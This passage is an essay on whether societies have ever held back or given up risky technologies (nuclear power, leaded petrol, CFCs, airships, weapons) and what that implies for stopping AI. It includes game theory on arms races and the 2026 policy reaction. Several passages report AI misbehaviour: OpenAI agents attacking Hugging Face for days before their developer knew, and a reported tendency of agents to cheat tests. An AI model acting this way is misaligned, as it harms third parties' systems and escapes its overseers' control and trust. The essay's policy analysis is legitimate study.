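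Gene therapy, which treats disease by putting genes into a patient's cells, took far longer to recover. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old who was controlling a liver disorder with diet and drugs, died four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania injected him with a virus carrying a corrective gene. Federal investigators found that the researchers had not properly reported earlier patients' side effects. The lead researcher also had a stake in a company that could profit from the work. In January 2000 the Food and Drug Administration stopped all human trials at the university's gene therapy institute.

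A different problem appeared in France, where doctors had successfully used gene therapy to treat children born without working immune systems. In several of them, the new gene landed beside one that controls cell growth and caused leukaemia. Regulators in several countries paused similar trials. Researchers switched to viruses that seemed safer for carrying genes into cells. Europe approved its first gene therapy in 2012, and the United States approved its first for an inherited disease in 2017. No country had banned gene therapy in the meantime. Much of the delay came from investors losing interest and the time needed to develop better viruses.

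### Restricted in some places

Countries have responded to the same nuclear accidents in very different ways. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 has not been shown to have killed anyone, but no American reactor begun after 1978 opened until 2023. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an AI Impacts essay on stalled technologies, attributes this to regulators who kept adding requirements until new plants became uneconomical. Regulation can't be the whole explanation, because utilities had been cancelling reactors since the mid-1970s as costs rose and demand slowed. The accident deepened that decline. Plants already running stayed open, and nuclear power has supplied about a fifth of American electricity since the late 1980s. The government had predicted in 1973 that it would supply more than half by 2000.

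The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 killed about 30 people within months, mostly from radiation sickness. A group of United Nations agencies later estimated that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people might eventually die from the radiation, and other estimates are higher. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and their last reactors closed in 1990. But the Soviet Union modified its other reactors of the same design and kept them running, and the last one at Chernobyl ran until 2000.

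Germany began its exit from nuclear power a decade before a tsunami caused three meltdowns at Fukushima in March 2011, though the exit is often described as a response to that accident. According to Money.pl's *Niemcy popełniły błąd* (2026), Gerhard Schröder's government agreed a gradual exit with the power companies in June 2001. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed that decision after Fukushima and closed eight of the 17 almost at once. The last three closed in April 2023. Bavaria is not at risk from a tsunami of that size, and a German safety commission found the country's plants better protected against flooding and power cuts than Fukushima had been. Merkel argued more generally that if a country as technically advanced as Japan could have an accident it had thought practically impossible, Germany's own estimates of the risk might be wrong too.

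Other countries have reversed their moves away from nuclear power. Swedish voters backed a phase-out in 1980, after Three Mile Island, and parliament set a 2010 deadline, but Sweden still has six reactors. South Korea dropped its phase-out in 2022, and Belgium repealed its own in 2025. Japan had shut down every reactor by May 2012, restarted the first in 2015 and had 14 back in service by the end of 2025. Taiwan, by contrast, closed its last reactor in May 2025.

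Germans are still arguing about their nuclear plants. The Money.pl headline includes the word "irreversible", but a group of former plant managers and nuclear experts disagreed in a letter to the government that month. They called a restart "a technically feasible and sensible option", according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). They know the plants well but are hardly neutral. Euronews' *Kernenergie* (2026) reports that in November another group of experts wanted a new direction in energy policy.

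People objected to supersonic passenger flight because of its noise, not because of crashes. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people along its path hear as a boom. In 1964 the US government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months, and about a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with the booms. Congress stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and two years later regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land. The Anglo-French Concorde was left mainly with routes across the Atlantic.

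A Concorde crashed near Paris in July 2000, killing 113 people. Engineers strengthened the fuel tanks and tyres, and the aircraft was carrying passengers again in November 2001. Its operators retired it in 2003 because it was losing money. The US ban on civil supersonic flight over land, imposed because of the sonic boom, lasted far longer than the grounding after the crash. It was still in force after half a century and seemed permanent, but in June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to replace it with noise limits. By then engineers had better ways to soften the boom or keep it from reaching the ground.

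### Given up

Passenger airships had a worse record than the Hindenburg alone suggests. The British airship R101 crashed in France in October 1930, killing 48 of the 54 people on board. Britain then scrapped the R101's sister ship and ended the programme. Germany's Graf Zeppelin flew more than a million miles without injuring a passenger, but it also used flammable hydrogen, and Germany withdrew it after the Hindenburg fire. Helium would have removed that danger, but the United States controlled nearly all the supply and refused to sell it to Nazi Germany. In 1939 Pan Am began carrying passengers across the Atlantic in flying boats, which took about a day instead of the two or three days by airship. Airships would probably have lost most of their passengers to aeroplanes anyway, though perhaps not as suddenly.

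Leaded petrol killed people almost from the start, but it stayed on sale for most of the twentieth century. Refiners added a lead compound to stop engines from knocking. In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery went mad and died from the fumes, and several cities and states banned the fuel. The manufacturer suspended sales in 1925 while a government committee investigated. The committee examined garage workers and drivers, found no clear signs of poisoning and saw no good reason for a ban, although it warned that harm might appear after longer exposure. Sales resumed in 1926.

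The warning was correct. Lead from exhaust was harming children's brains at doses too small to make anyone visibly ill. The United States began to restrict lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet pollution limits. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, though many small aircraft still use leaded fuel. Officials responded to the refinery deaths within days but took half a century to respond to the much greater harm from exhaust, because nobody could identify its victims.

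Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans, caused no accident. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that the gases would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured serious damage. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 first committed countries to halve production, and later amendments ended it almost completely. Scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover by about 2066.

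In both cases, people gave up a chemical but kept the machine that used it, whether a car or a refrigerator.

### What leaving nuclear power cost

Americans who stopped buying leaded petrol bought unleaded instead, and were healthier for it. When Germany closed reactors, it replaced much of their electricity by burning coal. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated the damage in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) explains that they trained a machine-learning model on records from 2010 to 2019 to predict each power station's hourly output from conditions such as demand, fuel prices and the supply of renewable energy. They then compared what happened after the closures with what the model predicted would have happened if the reactors had kept running.

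Coal and net imports replaced most of Germany's lost nuclear output. An early version of a paper on the phaseout estimated more than 1,000 extra deaths a year from air pollution and a total cost of $12.2 billion a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. Pollution accounted for $8.7 billion of that, or nearly $8 million for each of 1,100 deaths, so the total depends heavily on the value the economists put on a life. The published version lowered the cost estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths.

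Jarvis and colleagues conclude that anyone who thinks the closures were worth their cost must greatly overestimate the risk or the cost of a nuclear accident. A rough calculation supports this conclusion. The world's reactors have run for a combined 20,000 years or so, with two disasters on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima. That is one disaster per 10,000 years of reactor operation, so ten German reactors would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of one each year. If a disaster cost €200 billion, somewhat more than Japan's official estimate for Fukushima, closing the ten reactors would avoid an expected loss of €200 million a year. The lowest estimate of the closures' cost is 15 times that.

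The accident would have to cost €3 trillion for the benefits to equal the costs. Some estimates for densely populated countries are that high, but they describe the worst accident, not a typical one. The gap is wide, although the calculation leaves out nuclear waste and assumes that German reactors were about as safe as the world average.

The main criticism concerns what Germany would have done if it had kept its reactors open. Morris (2019) points out in *Renewables replace nuclear and lower emissions simultaneously* that emissions from German power stations fell by more than 15 percent between 2010 and 2017. From 2010 to 2018, annual nuclear output fell by 64.6 terawatt-hours, while annual wind and solar output grew by 91.8. This refutes the claim that German emissions rose, but the same wind and solar power could have replaced coal if the reactors had stayed open.

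Morris calls that "revisionist history", because many Germans had argued that renewables were unlikely to be built while nuclear plants kept running. In France, which kept its reactors, wind and solar grew by only 27.4 terawatt-hours. If the nuclear exit caused Germany's boom in renewables, some of the benefit should count in its favor. Deschenes says the costs remain even after allowing for faster investment in renewables. The comparison with France is also weaker than it looks, because France already had little coal to replace.

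Some estimates on the other side are stated too confidently. WePlanet's campaign report *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* estimates 24,000 deaths from extra coal burning by applying general health factors from the World Health Organization. Even 1,100 deaths every year from 2011 to 2025 would come to only about 16,000. A study by Jan Emblemsvåg claimed that Germany could have saved about €600 billion by keeping its reactors instead of speeding up renewables. *Critical response to the scientific article*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI, calls that analysis "not scientifically tenable".

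Japan's nuclear shutdown did harm by raising electricity prices. *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) compares regions that had depended heavily on nuclear power with regions that had not. After the shutdown, power companies imported more fossil fuel, and household prices rose by 38 percent in the Tokyo region but by only 14 or 15 percent in regions with almost no nuclear power. The researchers found that people used less electricity when it cost more, especially in winter, and that very cold weather killed more people when prices were higher. They estimated that the higher prices caused 1,280 additional deaths in 21 cities between 2011 and 2014. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the national total would be more than 4,500.

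Neidell and colleagues say that higher electricity prices after Japan's nuclear shutdown caused more deaths than the Fukushima accident itself. For the accident, they cite a projection of 130 eventual deaths from radiation and a count of 1,232 deaths linked to the evacuation, a total of 1,362. Their estimate of deaths from higher prices in the 21 cities they studied is slightly lower than that, so their claim depends on extending the estimate to the whole country. Expensive oil also raised electricity prices in those years, so the shutdown may not have caused all of these deaths.

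In *Energy Saving May Kill*, He and Tanaka (2023) estimate a much higher toll, about 7,710 premature deaths a year. They studied the government's campaigns to save electricity, which set targets of up to 15 percent in some regions and asked people to keep air conditioners at 28°C or use fans. Hot days became deadlier where the targets were higher. They calculate that price rises explain only 10 to 30 percent of the fall in electricity use, which may be why the study of prices found deaths in winter but not in summer. The two estimates overlap, so adding them would probably count some deaths twice.

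Most of the deaths He and Tanaka found came from a sudden shortage, and a country that built replacement power stations first would not have to ask people to turn off their air conditioning. Neidell and colleagues also distinguish between closing a working plant, which is cheap to run, and deciding not to build an expensive new one. Switching off AI models that hospitals and businesses already rely on would resemble Japan's shutdown. Deciding not to train a new model would cause no sudden shortage, because nobody depends on it yet, though people would lose whatever good it might have done.

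These costs had little effect on German opinion, at least in the first years when economists could have measured them. Deschenes cites a 2015 survey in which 81 percent of Germans supported the exit from nuclear power. He suggests that people remember the fear after Chernobyl, while hardly anyone can trace a death to a particular coal plant.

### What separated the outcomes

| Technology | Could engineers fix the cause? | What could people use instead? | Who bore the harm? |
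|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | Yes, with tested boilers and trained crews | Slower boats and roads, until railways spread | Passengers and crew |
| Comet | Yes, with a stronger cabin | Propeller aircraft | Passengers and crew |
| Polio vaccine | Yes, with filtering and better tests | Nothing | Children and people they infected |
| Recombinant DNA | The danger was unconfirmed, but containment was possible | Older laboratory methods | Nobody |
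| Gene therapy | Partly, with different viruses | Few treatments, depending on the disease | Patients in trials |
| Nuclear power in Germany | Partly, with better protection | Coal, imports and renewables | Mostly people breathing coal smoke after the exit |
| Supersonic flight over land | Not at the time | Ordinary jets | People under the flight path |
| Passenger airships | Yes, with helium, but Germany couldn't buy it | Ships and aeroplanes | Passengers and crew |
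| Leaded petrol | No, because the lead itself was the poison | Unleaded petrol | Everyone, especially children |
| CFCs | No, because the gas itself destroyed ozone | New refrigerants and propellants | Everyone |

Technologies usually survived when engineers could find and fix the cause of their accidents. Investigators could burst a boiler, or tear open a Comet airliner in a water tank, and see what had failed. With leaded petrol and CFCs, the harm came from the ingredient that made the product work, so the product could not be fixed. The dispute about OpenAI's agents therefore matters a great deal, because a badly designed test could be fixed, like the Comet's window, but a tendency to cheat that comes from training for success itself would be more like lead in petrol.

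A fix does not always save a technology, though. Airships could have used helium, and a higher sea wall and backup generators on higher ground could have protected Fukushima. Germany still left nuclear power because its leaders had stopped trusting the process for deciding which accidents are too unlikely to prepare for, and repairing the last fault does little to restore that trust.

All three technologies that people gave up had a substitute or soon would, though it did not have to be ready when the argument began. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, had cut back its research on replacements in the early 1980s and sped it up when international limits looked likely, so the threat of a ban helped produce the substitute that made the ban practical. But the first replacements for CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which countries agreed in 2016 to phase down as well, and the coal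 that Germany burned in place of nuclear power killed people. Whether AI has a substitute depends on the task. A company that does without a more capable coding agent can use its present one, but a patient waiting for a drug that only a better model could discover has no alternative.

It also mattered whether the people harmed by a technology benefited from it. Families who feared polio took on the vaccine's risk but also gained its protection, so they had reason to want it fixed. People under a supersonic flight path heard the boom and got no benefit. But people who were harmed had little influence unless they knew about the harm. Oklahoma City's residents complained during the sonic boom tests, while parents could not see what lead was doing to their children.

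Competition could make restraint expensive. Britain was right to ground the Comet, but an American company took the market. Biologists could pause some recombinant DNA research in 1974 because relatively few laboratories could do the work, and most wanted to stay in good standing with the others. The countries that wrote the Montreal Protocol limited competition by restricting trade in CFCs with any country that stayed out, and rich countries set up a fund to help poorer ones switch. Staying out therefore offered little advantage, and every country eventually joined.

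Nuclear power had no such agreement, and China went on to build dozens of reactors while Germany closed its own. AI Impacts nevertheless argues that restraint in one country can slow a technology everywhere, because invention depends on a few places with the right people and money. It notes that countries still building reactors mostly use designs from before 1970. China's reactors partly support this argument and partly contradict it, because construction moved abroad more easily than invention did. AI Impacts concedes that AI research is easier to do remotely and that anyone can copy a finished model as software. But training a leading model takes large numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Preventing a dangerous model from being built is therefore easier than stopping its spread afterwards.

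## Does history show that new technologies are never given up?

People do sometimes give up a technology, as they did with airships, leaded petrol and CFCs. But none of these changed the world as much as electricity did, and people who oppose stopping AI usually compare it with inventions that had effects on that scale. In July 2023 Bill Gates compared AI with the car. "We didn't ban cars," he wrote in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2023), and he listed the speed limits, licences and drink-driving laws that countries adopted instead. Hopkins (2025) claims more generally in *The False Choice* that "resistance alone has never stopped technologies offering substantial economic advantages."

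The argument behind such remarks has three premises:

1. Every transformative technology did harm, and some people wanted to stop it.
2. Retreat never settled the matter, because societies kept the technology and learned to manage it.
3. AI is a transformative technology.

Some people conclude that calls to stop AI will fail, and others that the calls are mistaken. The first is a forecast and the second a judgement, so a person can accept either one alone. Hopkins expects AI to spread wherever it is useful, but wants governments to measure the harm and support the people it affects. When American telephone companies replaced switchboard operators with machines, the operators suffered less in cities with transition programmes, although the machines were the same everywhere.

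The founders of the automation company Mechanize accept both conclusions. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water eventually reaches the bottom. They argue separately that automating every job would be good because it would bring cures and great wealth.

Early opponents of new technologies are easy to find. In the 1470s a monk in Venice, Filippo de Strata, told the city's ruler that the pen was a virgin and the printing press a whore. By 1936 several American cities had banned car radios, according to Human Progress, because people feared they would distract drivers or drown out fire engines. But many of Hopkins's examples are people defending their work, such as the Belgian lamplighters who smashed electric lamps. Such people had little power over the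 businesses that stood to gain. Scientists who warned of a danger to everyone, as Molina and Rowland did over the ozone layer, have sometimes been much more successful. They are a closer comparison for people who fear an AI catastrophe.

### Why abandoned technologies are missing from the list

We call a technology transformative only after millions of people have adopted it and it has changed how they live, so an abandoned technology is never called transformative. Suppose that 20 inventions all look capable of transforming society, and that people give up eight of them. Historians later describe the other 12 as transformative and find that people kept every one. Their list includes no abandoned technologies, even though people gave up 40 percent of the original 20.

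Nuclear power grew less than the American government once predicted, and people now treat it as one source of power among several. If it had grown as much as predicted, they would probably cite it alongside the car as proof that alarm about a new technology passes.

A fair test would take the technologies that well-informed people in, say, 1950 expected to be transformative, and count those that societies later gave up out of fear. Nobody seems to have made such a count, so the true figure could be eight in 20 or one in 20. The selection effect is a reason to distrust the perfect record, but it isn't evidence that societies often gave technologies up.

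People also remember warnings selectively. An 1881 newspaper article that called bicycles "the most dangerous thing to life and property ever invented" still circulates because it is funny. Fewer people remember Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector who reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers. Britain didn't ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. Hopkins concedes that critics of earlier technologies often identified real harms, such as the car's contribution to climate change, even though they didn't stop those technologies. The bicycle example is a weak reply to a warning about AI unless we know what share of past warnings came true, and nobody has worked that out.

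### Technologies that people held back

In 2022 many people who worried about AI still thought that slowing it down was unrealistic. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, replied that restraint is common. She lists about ten technologies that she guesses have substantial economic value, but where concern about safety or ethics has drastically slowed research or use. They include nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. She says American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

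Most of these are examples of delay. They support Grace's point that slowing a technology is not a radical idea, but they are weaker evidence that people give technologies up. Fracking, for example, now produces most of the natural gas in the United States. Grace also lists chemical and biological weapons, though she wonders whether they are useful enough to count. Her best example is the cloning and genetic modification of humans. Countries with very different cultures have avoided both without a worldwide treaty, and a Chinese scientist who edited the genes of babies went to prison.

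AI Impacts, the research group that Grace helped to found, set a stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts a case only if someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The group has investigated three cases. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value forgone at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century for geoengineering, and at $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year for nuclear power. The third case is the challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. AI Impacts estimates that such trials could have saved at least 100,000 lives during the covid pandemic, and more than a trillion dollars.

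AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* says the biggest reason to doubt the three cases is that it isn't clear who would have received the money. Everyone might benefit from a cooler planet, but no company could charge them for it. Pfizer might have earned little extra by finishing its covid vaccine two months earlier. The actual incentive could have been nearer $10 billion than $1 trillion. AI companies can charge for each use of a model, so they have a much more direct incentive to go ahead.

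The researchers also found their cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching, so the cases can show that such restraint is possible but not how often it happens. The restraint on geoengineering, one of the three cases, may not last. In 2025 ARIA, a British government research agency, announced funding for small outdoor geoengineering experiments.

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, has a much longer list. He defines restraint as a decision to hold back indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he argues that there are surprisingly many cases, including some technologies that people at the time thought inevitable. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union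 all abandoned weapons that would have scattered radioactive dust, even though an attempt at a treaty had failed. Maas thinks we underestimate restraint because people are much less likely to remember weapons that were never built.

Maas has collected about 160 possible examples of technologies being given up, but says that many need much more analysis. The difficulty is usually knowing why the technology was given up. There would have been few targets that Teller's bomb could destroy and a smaller one couldn't. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, so they weren't making a choice about risk. Maas attributes the early electric car's decline to drivers who found petrol engines more masculine, but poor batteries are at least as good an explanation, and electric cars came back when batteries improved. He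 accepts that reasons are hard to separate, and says that fear of the risks, treaty commitments or public pressure decided the matter in only a few cases.

### Technologies without a substitute

Barnett and colleagues have a good reply to lists like these. Countries could do without nuclear power because they had coal, oil and gas. Human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage, and it has been possible for only about a generation. They argue that the true test is a technology that has no substitute and offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", and that attempts to prevent the development of such a technology fail.

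This claim is narrower than the one about the stream, and Drago objects in *Technocalvinism* that nobody could refute it. If people give up a technology, Barnett and colleagues can say that its advantage wasn't decisive, and if people later adopt it, that it was inevitable. The objection would hold if they judged the advantage only by what happened, but anyone can set the criteria beforehand, such as whether a technology is useful in most industries, has no close substitute and pays for itself within a few years. Electricity, engines and computers all meet these criteria, and no country that could afford them has given them up for good. Some Amish communities refuse to connect their homes to the public grid, but they live in a country that uses it.

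There are very few such technologies, however. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, counts about half a dozen in modern times. A common rule for small samples, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After six adoptions in six cases, it gives a seven in eight chance that people will keep the next such technology. The rule is crude, and the six cases are not independent, since computers need electricity. Still, six cases are enough to suggest that people will probably keep the next one, though not to show that they always will.

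Barnett and colleagues also argue that inventions appear once the conditions for them are in place. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way to make aluminium, and in 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day. This is good evidence that stopping one inventor seldom stops an invention. It is weaker evidence on whether a law binding all inventors could stop one, because nobody was trying to prevent the telephone.

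Some inventions also go unused for a long time. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but Grace points out that nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. In 1930, about 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illness. Drago notes that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport. Evidently, people can take years to act on an economic incentive, even when nobody is resisting it.

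Drago's own example is renewable energy. Governments and investors paid for solar and wind power while it was still too expensive to compete, and it now competes with coal. So people can create a substitute rather than wait for one. Drago wants people to do the same with AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. Barnett and colleagues answer that a person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, while a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. They may well be right about cleaning. Whether the same is true of teaching or government depends partly on what people want from a teacher or a minister, and we can't learn that from the history of engines.

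### Bans between rivals

Restraint is hardest between military rivals. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, then secretly built a vast programme to make such weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the real cause until 1992. The convention had no inspectors who could have checked.

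Inspectors help, but they don't prevent every breach. International investigators found that Syria used sarin in 2017, four years after it joined the treaty banning chemical weapons. Countries can also leave a treaty openly when they feel threatened. AI Impacts lists land mines among the cases of restraint it hasn't examined, but in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all neighbours of Russia, began withdrawing from the treaty banning land mines.

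Barnett and colleagues regard nuclear weapons as the best comparison for AI because they have no substitute. Maas counts 31 to 38 countries that pursued or considered a nuclear weapons programme, and most of them gave it up. South Africa dismantled six finished bombs. But many of the countries that held back had a powerful ally to protect them, and South Africa acted as the threats around it were fading. The countries that led the arms race kept their weapons. Treaties have done better at limiting tests and the number of nuclear powers, and AI Impacts notes that the most powerful bomb ever was exploded in 1961.

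A dangerous technology doesn't always produce a race. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor observe that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. An accident at a power station hurts mainly the country that built it, so each government had its own reason to be careful.

Grace extends the point with a simple game in which two countries each decide whether to build a weapon. A country that builds loses one unit, and if it builds alone it takes ten units from the other. In this arms race each country does better by building, whatever the other does. Grace then adds a 50 percent chance that, if either country builds, both lose everything they have, which is ten units each. A country that builds alone now loses one unit on average, so it should hold back if its rival does. If the rival builds, a country loses ten units by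 holding back and an average of six by building, so it should build too.

With the same payoffs, a country should always build if the chance of destruction is below 45 percent, and never build if it is above 90 percent. In between, it should do whatever it expects its rival to do. The numbers are invented. Extinction would be a loss of far more than ten units, so holding back would make sense at a much lower risk, as long as the rival also held back. The game also assumes that both governments believe the danger is real. A government that puts the risk near zero, as an accelerationist might, is still in the ordinary arms race, and a treaty would have to restrain it.

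### Does AI belong with electricity?

Even if people never give up technologies like electricity, the argument works only if AI is one of them. ITIF's *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary*, from September 2025, argues that it is. The mathematics of neural networks dates from the 1940s, and the recent leap came mainly from more data and cheaper computing power. On this view, people will manage AI's dangers as they managed those of every important technology before it, by adjusting rules and practices as they go. The business scholar Amar Bhidé similarly argues in Project Syndicate's *The Boring Truth About AI* that courts, police and lawmakers adapted to aircraft and mobile phones while engineers were still developing them.

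Narayanan and Kapoor add that there is usually time for this. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly raised productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers to benefit from it. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, people were also using AI less intensively than the headlines suggested. In an August 2024 survey, 40 percent of American adults reported using generative AI, but this use accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours.

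A technology with a long history can still have a sudden effect. Physicists had studied the atomic nucleus for decades before an atomic bomb destroyed a city in a moment in 1945. ITIF's article also relies on people continuing to oversee AI in almost every complex field. Ten months after the article appeared, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for days before OpenAI knew they were responsible.

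Doomers reply that earlier societies could learn from their accidents only because they survived them. If an AI accident could kill everyone, past success in fixing technologies after accidents would not help predict what happens next.

Critics answer that this assumes the catastrophe the two sides are arguing about. They are right that assuming AI might kill everyone does not show that AI is different. But anyone who argues from history that we will learn to manage AI as we managed electricity also makes a disputed assumption, that AI accidents will leave us able to learn. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* remarks that contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them, which describes this disagreement well.

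Our view of AI's prospects depends largely on what we compare it with. Most important technologies have left people healthier and richer, so AI looks promising if we compare it with them. It looks worse if we compare it with meetings between a more capable group and a less capable one, such as European settlers and the peoples they conquered, or humans and other apes, because the less capable group usually did badly. The first comparison assumes that AI systems will remain tools, and the second that they will have aims of their own and the power to pursue them. We can't tell from history which assumption is true, so people have to look at how AI systems behave and how developers train them.

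In a 2023 statement quoted in Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, Sam Altman said OpenAI would release weaker systems first, to learn from them and avoid having only "one shot to get it right". This helps only with faults that already appear in the weaker systems.

A catastrophe also wouldn't require an AI with aims of its own. In January 2026, Gates wrote that the danger of a group using open-source AI to design a biological weapon is now greater than that of a natural pandemic (Fortune, 2026). He still wants AI to be managed better, not halted. But the comparison he made with cars in 2023 fits this danger poorly, because a careless driver can't kill a million people. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on controlling the materials and equipment for such weapons, since information about them is already online.

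### Which kinds of restraint have precedents?

Stopping AI could mean many things, and some have much better precedents than others.

| Kind of restraint | Precedent | How well it held | Comparable proposal for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short pause to agree on precautions | Recombinant DNA research | Well, among a small number of laboratories | The six-month pause in the 2023 letter |
| A lasting ban on one product or practice within a wider field | Human cloning, CFCs | Well so far | A ban on superintelligence that allows other AI |
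| Government control of an essential material | Enriched uranium | Fairly well, though several countries built bombs | Monitoring of advanced chips |
| A ban on a weapon that rivals may want | Biological weapons | The Soviet Union broke it in secret | A treaty between the United States and China |
| Giving up a general-purpose technology everywhere | None | | An end to all AI |

Many people who want to stop AI are asking for something in the middle of the table. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay in favour of international limits, proposes holding AI's general ability to about the human level while leaving a large industry making useful tools. It calls the idea that superintelligence is inevitable "a choice masquerading as fate". *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that private companies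 may not enrich uranium without government oversight, however useful the cheap energy would be. Its other examples, such as licences for hairdressers, show only that governments regulate a great deal, which accelerationists already complain about.

The comparison with cloning is imperfect because a cloned baby is much easier to recognise than a superintelligence in training. AI Impacts notes that a data centre training an AI system may be hard to tell apart from one updating a search engine. Maas adds that past restraint was easier when a technology had no profitable uses during its development, or when a single institution controlled it, and neither is true of AI. Limits on use may also slow the development of AI less than they slowed that of nuclear power. Once utilities stopped building reactors, engineers lost the chance to learn how to build them cheaply, but an AI company can keep improving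 a model it never releases.

Most of the worldwide pauses that AI Impacts found have lasted about 50 years, so they are no evidence that a ban could last for 1,000. But 50 years would give safety researchers a long time to work, and even Barnett and colleagues accept that a ban can delay a technology.

The forecast that people will adopt AI could therefore be correct without being a reason to hurry. Anyone who predicted in 1926 that refiners would sell leaded petrol almost everywhere for decades would have been right, but the petrol still damaged children's brains. Even if advanced AI is coming whatever anyone does, it matters whether it comes before people know how to control it, and who is harmed in the meantime.

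Predicting that nobody will stop AI can also make that outcome more likely. In the middle range of Grace's game, each country holds back if it trusts the other to do so, and races if it expects the other to race. A government that hears often enough that nobody can stop AI has a reason to build it first, even if it would have preferred that nobody build it.

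## Have AI incidents led to restraint?

If each government races because it expects the others to, something has to change those expectations. Many people have hoped that a disaster of limited size, a "Chernobyl moment" for AI, would do so by convincing governments and companies of the danger while they still had time to act. The Hugging Face intrusion is the best test of that hope so far, because many people inside and outside the industry called it a warning shot.

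### What disasters do to laws

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied American disasters in *After Disaster* (1997). He defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or shows that greater harm is possible, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. He found that attention rises quickly after such an event, but the law changes mainly where an organised group has a proposal ready. Seismologists and engineers used large earthquakes to press for research and safer buildings. No comparable group of experts pressed for action after hurricanes, and Congress mostly debated relief for the victims.

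Passing a law after an accident takes time, even when a proposal is ready. Congress had been arguing about oil-spill bills since the 1970s when the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in March 1989, and it still didn't pass the Oil Pollution Act until August 1990, 17 months later. In early December 2026, less than five months had passed since the Hugging Face intrusion, so the lack of a new law by then is only weak evidence that none will come.

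### From July to December 2026

OpenAI acted first. In a late July interview, Sam Altman said the company had paused training after the intrusion, which he called the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". Astral Codex Ten points out that he did not say whether the pause covered one model or all of them. OpenAI also deactivated the unreleased prototype that had taken part in the attack.

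On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* names Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the first signatories, and Willison later counted 1,324 signatories. They asked for less than the headlines suggested, requesting American support for an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI, according to the text that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that these tools are for slowing down if that ever becomes necessary.

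The journalist Shakeel Hashim, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, thinks the letter was mainly meant to let everyone know that the others might be willing to stop. If they all are, the government could solve the problem between American companies by regulating them, but China would still be a harder problem. Nate Soares thought the letter was too little, too late.

Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* describes two bills that members of both parties had introduced by the end of July. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would apply much of the Californian and New York approach nationwide, including published safety plans and incident reports, and add an emergency power to shut systems down. But it would permanently override state laws and leave enforcement to one official in the Commerce Department, so nobody else could act if that official did not want to.

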